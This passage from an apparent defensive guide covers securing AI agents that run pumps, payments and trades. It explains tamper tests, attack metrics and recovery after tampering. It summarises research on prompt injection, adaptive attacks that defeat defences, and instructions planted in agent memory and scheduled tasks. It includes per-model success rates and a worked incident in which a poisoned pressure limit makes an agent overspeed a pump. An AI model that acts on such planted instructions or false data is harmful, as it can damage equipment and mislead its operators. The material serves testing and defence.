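| Paying a supplier's new account | A message from the supplier's system | A call to a number already on file |
| Trading above the usual limit | News and prices from one server | A price from another vendor over another route |
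| Running a downloaded installer | A checksum on the same page | The publisher's signature, checked with a key the runtime already has |
| Changing the agent's endpoint or access rights | An instruction file in the project | Approval from an administrator outside the agent's account |

The gate should choose the second source for confirmation and fetch the evidence itself, because false data can influence the agent's choice. A person who approves the action should see that evidence, not just the agent's explanation.

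Confirmation takes time, and smart-meter readings like those in Xia's study take minutes to arrive. That delay is acceptable for a payment but not for a trade that has to happen within seconds, so such trades must rely mainly on a strict limit on the amount. Xia suggests reserving the independent check for requests close to the limit, since the check rarely rejects other requests. But the prediction that a request is far from the limit must not be based on data the attacker could have changed.

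If no confirmation arrives, the agent should normally keep the equipment as it is. An attacker who blocks the second source can then delay the restart but can't trigger it. If the pump cools something that overheats within minutes, waiting is dangerous too, and the plant needs a simple controller or a person on site who can decide without the agent.

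## Testing the defences and recovering after tampering

Suppose the plant has added signatures, freshness checks, a second gauge and limits on the agent's actions. To find out whether these defences work together, someone has to tamper with a message and see what the agent does. The tests should run on an isolated copy of the deployment, with the same runtime, model and intermediaries but a simulated pump and accounts that can't spend money.

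### A tamper test

1. Run each routine task at least 20 times with nothing altered. Save every message, tool call and final answer, along with the target systems' own records.
2. Choose one point on the path map and place a proxy there.
3. Repeat the runs through the proxy without changing anything.
4. Repeat them again with one controlled change to one message.
5. Compare the tool calls, their arguments and the targets' records with the normal runs, then compare the final text.
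6. Fix whatever failed, repeat the identical change, and rerun the normal tasks in case the fix blocks honest messages.

Testers need more than one clean run for comparison, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared against a single clean run, three of the four faults tested would have looked harmful, although their effect on the final state was within normal variation.

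The third step measures the effect of the proxy itself. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) includes such a run in its tests of a proxy that delays, drops or alters tool results. The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 in that run to 3.23 with faults. The faults imitated accidents, so a deliberate attacker could do more harm.

For the fourth step, *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a clean run and replays its tool responses with exactly one changed. If the agent then makes a call that wasn't in the recording, the call goes to the real tool. *AgentCheck* then applies a fix and repeats the same fault to see whether the fix worked. For the weakest agent tested, retrying raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but no fix raised the pass rate on out-of-date data above about 4 in 10.

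If the deployment checks freshness, the runtime should reject every saved response that is replayed, so the test service has to sign a new response for each run. The proxy can alter responses between the signer and the runtime to test the signature check. Altering them before signing imitates a compromised source and tests the content checks and limits.

An agent's final message can hide an earlier harmful action. In one test in *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a tool falsely reported that it had changed a flight reservation. Agents relied on the report in 101 of 141 runs. In 27 of those, they saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the report, and in 26 of the 27 they no longer stood by it at the end. A tester who read only the last message in those 26 runs would have missed the mistake. The log should therefore record when the agent first used the false value and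 whether it had already seen evidence against it.

### Six changes to try

| Change | How to make it | Safe behaviour | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | Change false to true in the gateway | The runtime rejects the message and raises an alarm | The pump starts, and the log shows a clear check |
| Omission | Discard "work started" and every later status | The last status expires and the agent holds the restart | The agent restarts the pump on the old status |
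| Delay | Hold each status for ten minutes | The agent waits and rejects the late status as out of date | The agent treats the late status as current |
| Replay | Resend last Tuesday's signed "work finished" | The runtime rejects its number and time, even after restarting | The signature is valid, so the agent assumes the technician has left |
| Missing signature | Remove the signature and leave the rest intact | The runtime rejects the message, as it would one with a false signature | The runtime assumes that the source doesn't sign and accepts it |
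| Lost connection | Cut the connection just before the tool acts, then just after in a second test | The runtime asks the target what happened before retrying | The plant gets two orders, or none while the agent reports one |

An agent may not report a problem with a tool's data unless the tool returns an error. In Kraishan's tests, agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors, 58.8% of trials with plausible wrong values, and 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. Telling two Claude models to check each result made no clear difference.

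In the preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied interrupted tool calls. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, simpler runtimes repeated the action 117 times. A fuller version, which logged each action and gave it a fixed ID that the target recognised, never did. But when the runtime couldn't ask the target what had happened after a crash, all 100 relevant trials remained unresolved, although no action was repeated. Tests therefore need to check whether the runtime can resolve interrupted actions as well as whether it avoids repeating them. The fuller version handled about one-seventh as many actions in the same time as the simplest, a slowdown that is easier to accept for payments and restarts than for routine updates.

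### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked runs in which the attacker reached the goal | Judging by the agent's text instead of the target's records |
| Task completion | Share of runs that finish the user's task, with and without an attack | Reporting only one of the two |
| False-positive rate | Share of honest messages that the defence blocks | Leaving out honest messages that are late or reformatted |
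| Time to detection | Time from the altered message's arrival to the alarm | Leaving undetected cases out of the report |
| Added latency | Extra time with the defence on, using the same proxy | Reporting the average but not the slowest cases |

The measures have to be read together. An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero but completes no work, and an alarm that sounds two seconds after the pump starts is too late to prevent the restart.

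### What zero successes can show

If an attack works with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 100 runs,

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If an attack fails in all 100 test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 23 independent attempts. The upper limit after n runs with no successes is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

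The runs must also be independent. If a tester runs ten tasks ten times each, and every task gives the same result each time, the 100 runs count as only ten, and the limit rises to 26%. For a signature check, altering every signed field once is more useful than altering the same field 100 times.

### How a test can flatter a defence

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. Attack success rates for most of the defences were originally reported as near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found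 the same pattern, with success rates of up to 50.0% against defences that had done well on fixed tests. However, it used a subset of cases already known to be vulnerable.

When an attempt to adapt an attack to a defence fails, that is little evidence that the defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist injection, tested the method against an automated attacker that got no feedback it could learn from, and did not count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness.

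An attacker can't get past a correct signature check by rewording a message, but can adapt to range checks, detectors and command filters. Xia's improved safety gate, for instance, approved most unsafe requests when the attack was designed for it. The tester should therefore know the plant's limits, timeouts and approved domains, and should be able to revise the attack after each failure.

Simulated routes can make a defence look better than it is, as in the *MIRROR* tests, where every route shared one backend. A plant that relies on several routes should have the tester take over everything that one provider or one administrator's password controls.

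Results from one model may not hold for another, so the tests should be repeated whenever the model changes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker extracted every secret from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro within ten rounds, but took longer to extract all three from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A larger model is not necessarily safer either. Iannillo and colleagues found that a model with 120 billion parameters kept no more of its normal score under faults than one with 20 billion.

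### Recovering after tampering

The order of the steps matters, because an agent that is still running can act on false data while people investigate.

1. Stop consequential actions. Use a control outside the agent, and pause its scheduled tasks as well. If the equipment can't safely stop, hand it to a person or a simple controller.
2. Cut the channel. Block it at the firewall or broker and close open connections. If this came first, the agent might retry or carry on with old data.
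3. Preserve the logs. Copy the agent's memory, task list and records before anyone cleans them, along with logs from the source, the intermediaries and the targets. Store the copies where the attacker can't reach them.
4. Revoke every token and key that the attacker could have read or used. If someone is using a stolen token right now, revoke it before copying the logs.
5. Find the last trustworthy message. Compare what the agent received with the source's own records. A valid signature isn't enough if the attacker may have had the key. Without reliable records, distrust everything since the earliest time the attacker could have had access.
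6. Trace later decisions. List every action, memory entry, scheduled task and message to another agent that may have depended on data received after that point.
7. Undo what can be undone. Check the targets' records to find out what the agent really did, and correct anyone who received false information.
8. Restart from a clean state. Restore memory and scheduled tasks from before the tampering, re-enter later items only after checking them, and repeat the original attack before letting the agent act again.

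Securing the channel does not remove anything the agent saved during the attack, so the last step is still necessary.

### How one altered input persists

Xu and colleagues measured this persistence in *After the Attacker Leaves*. Their attacker places one instruction in an email, web page, document or tool result, then has no further access. The tests cover 12 personal-assistant scenarios, such as banking and shopping, with 101 attack tasks. Of these, 30 use scheduled tasks, 36 use memory, and the rest are the same-session attacks covered in the first section.

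The agent runtime, Nanobot, loads a memory file into the model's system prompt and tells the model to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. It also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to carry out the tasks in a second file. The researchers measured whether the agent saved the instruction, then whether it acted on it in five new sessions, using fixed rules instead of a model to judge the results. An attack's overall success rate is

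P(saved) × P(acted on, if saved)

The table gives the number of attack tasks, out of 30 that use scheduled tasks and 36 that use memory.

| Model | Scheduled task: saved | Acted on, session 1 / 5 | Memory: saved | Acted on, session 1 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 / 3 | 8 | 6 / 6 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 / 10 | 9 | 4 / 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 / 15 | 17 | 11 / 13 |
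| Qwen3 235B | 28 | 23 / 21 | 24 | 16 / 15 |

The models differed most in whether they saved the instruction. When it was in the task file, they nearly always carried it out at least once. The small declines by the fifth session amount to one or two tasks.

The memory results come from conditions that favoured the attacker, because each new session included a request that suited the saved instruction. In a follow-up with GLM-5 and Qwen3, the instruction often took effect when the user repeated or rephrased the original request. It never took effect in 34 trials with an unrelated request, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of about 8%. Scheduled tasks do not depend on a user request.

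The researchers tried three defences. The table shows the first and third, with overall success across both routes.

| Defence | Qwen3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 24.2% | 16.7% |
| Safety principles in the prompt | 77.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| A label marking saved text as untrusted | 48.5% | 12.1% | 3.0% |

Both defences worked mainly by making agents less likely to save the instruction, rather than less likely to act on it later. The principles also lowered Claude's score on ordinary tasks from 87.9% to 78.6%. The second defence told agents that they could edit or delete suspicious entries, but none did so in any later session.

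With a different runtime, Hermes, the success rate of memory attacks fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3 and from 8.3% to 2.8% for GPT-5.4. Hermes's scanner for malicious text recognised none of the 89 files used in the attacks, and the researchers credit the models' own caution for the drop. They suggest controls outside the model, such as quarantining new memory entries and restricting where the agent can send data, but did not test them.

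Waiting for an agent's memory to clear itself is not a reliable way to recover from tampering. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening, summarising and ranking memories did not reliably remove malicious instructions. It recommends recording where each entry came from. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker plants false records of past successes, which the agent later imitates without checking their source.

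These studies planted instructions or examples. A false number might be harder to stop, because the untrusted label is meant to make the agent treat saved text as data, and the attacker wants the agent to use the number as data.

### An incident that outlasted the repair

Suppose pump 4 has a pressure limit of 6 bar, which the agent looks up in the plant's equipment register.

- Monday, 09:00: An intruder in the gateway changes the register's answer from 6 to 9. The agent saves "pump 4 limit: 9 bar" to memory.
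- Tuesday, 14:00: Engineers remove the intruder, rebuild the gateway and start signing the register's answers. All six tamper tests pass.
- Wednesday, 02:00: A scheduled task tells the agent to speed up the pump if the pressure is below 80% of the limit. A genuine, signed reading shows 5.5 bar. The agent calculates 80% of 9, gets 7.2, and speeds up the pump. With the true limit, the threshold would have been 4.8 and the agent would have left the pump alone.
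- Wednesday, 02:20: The pressure passes 6 bar, a relief valve opens and an alarm calls the engineer.

The engineer switches the pump to manual control, pauses the agent's scheduled tasks and disconnects the agent from the register. She copies the memory file and logs, then revokes the tokens that passed through the old gateway, which were still valid after Tuesday's repair.

The register's log shows it sent 6 on Monday at 09:00, while the agent's log shows it received 9. The last answer that matches in both logs is from 08:40. The engineer searches forward from there and finds the memory entry, the overnight speed change, an order for a seal chosen for the 9-bar limit, and a message giving the contractor's agent the same figure. She restores the old speed, cancels the order before it ships and has the contractor correct its agent's memory. A technician inspects the pump, because lowering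 the speed won't repair any damage.

She then restores the agent's memory from Sunday's backup and checks each later entry before adding it back. Tuesday's tests changed only messages in transit, so she adds a test that writes a false limit directly into the memory of a test copy of the agent. The copy speeds up the simulated pump again. She changes the runtime so that it fetches the signed limit from the register before every speed change and refuses the change if the fetch fails. She repeats the test before reconnecting the agent to the real pump.
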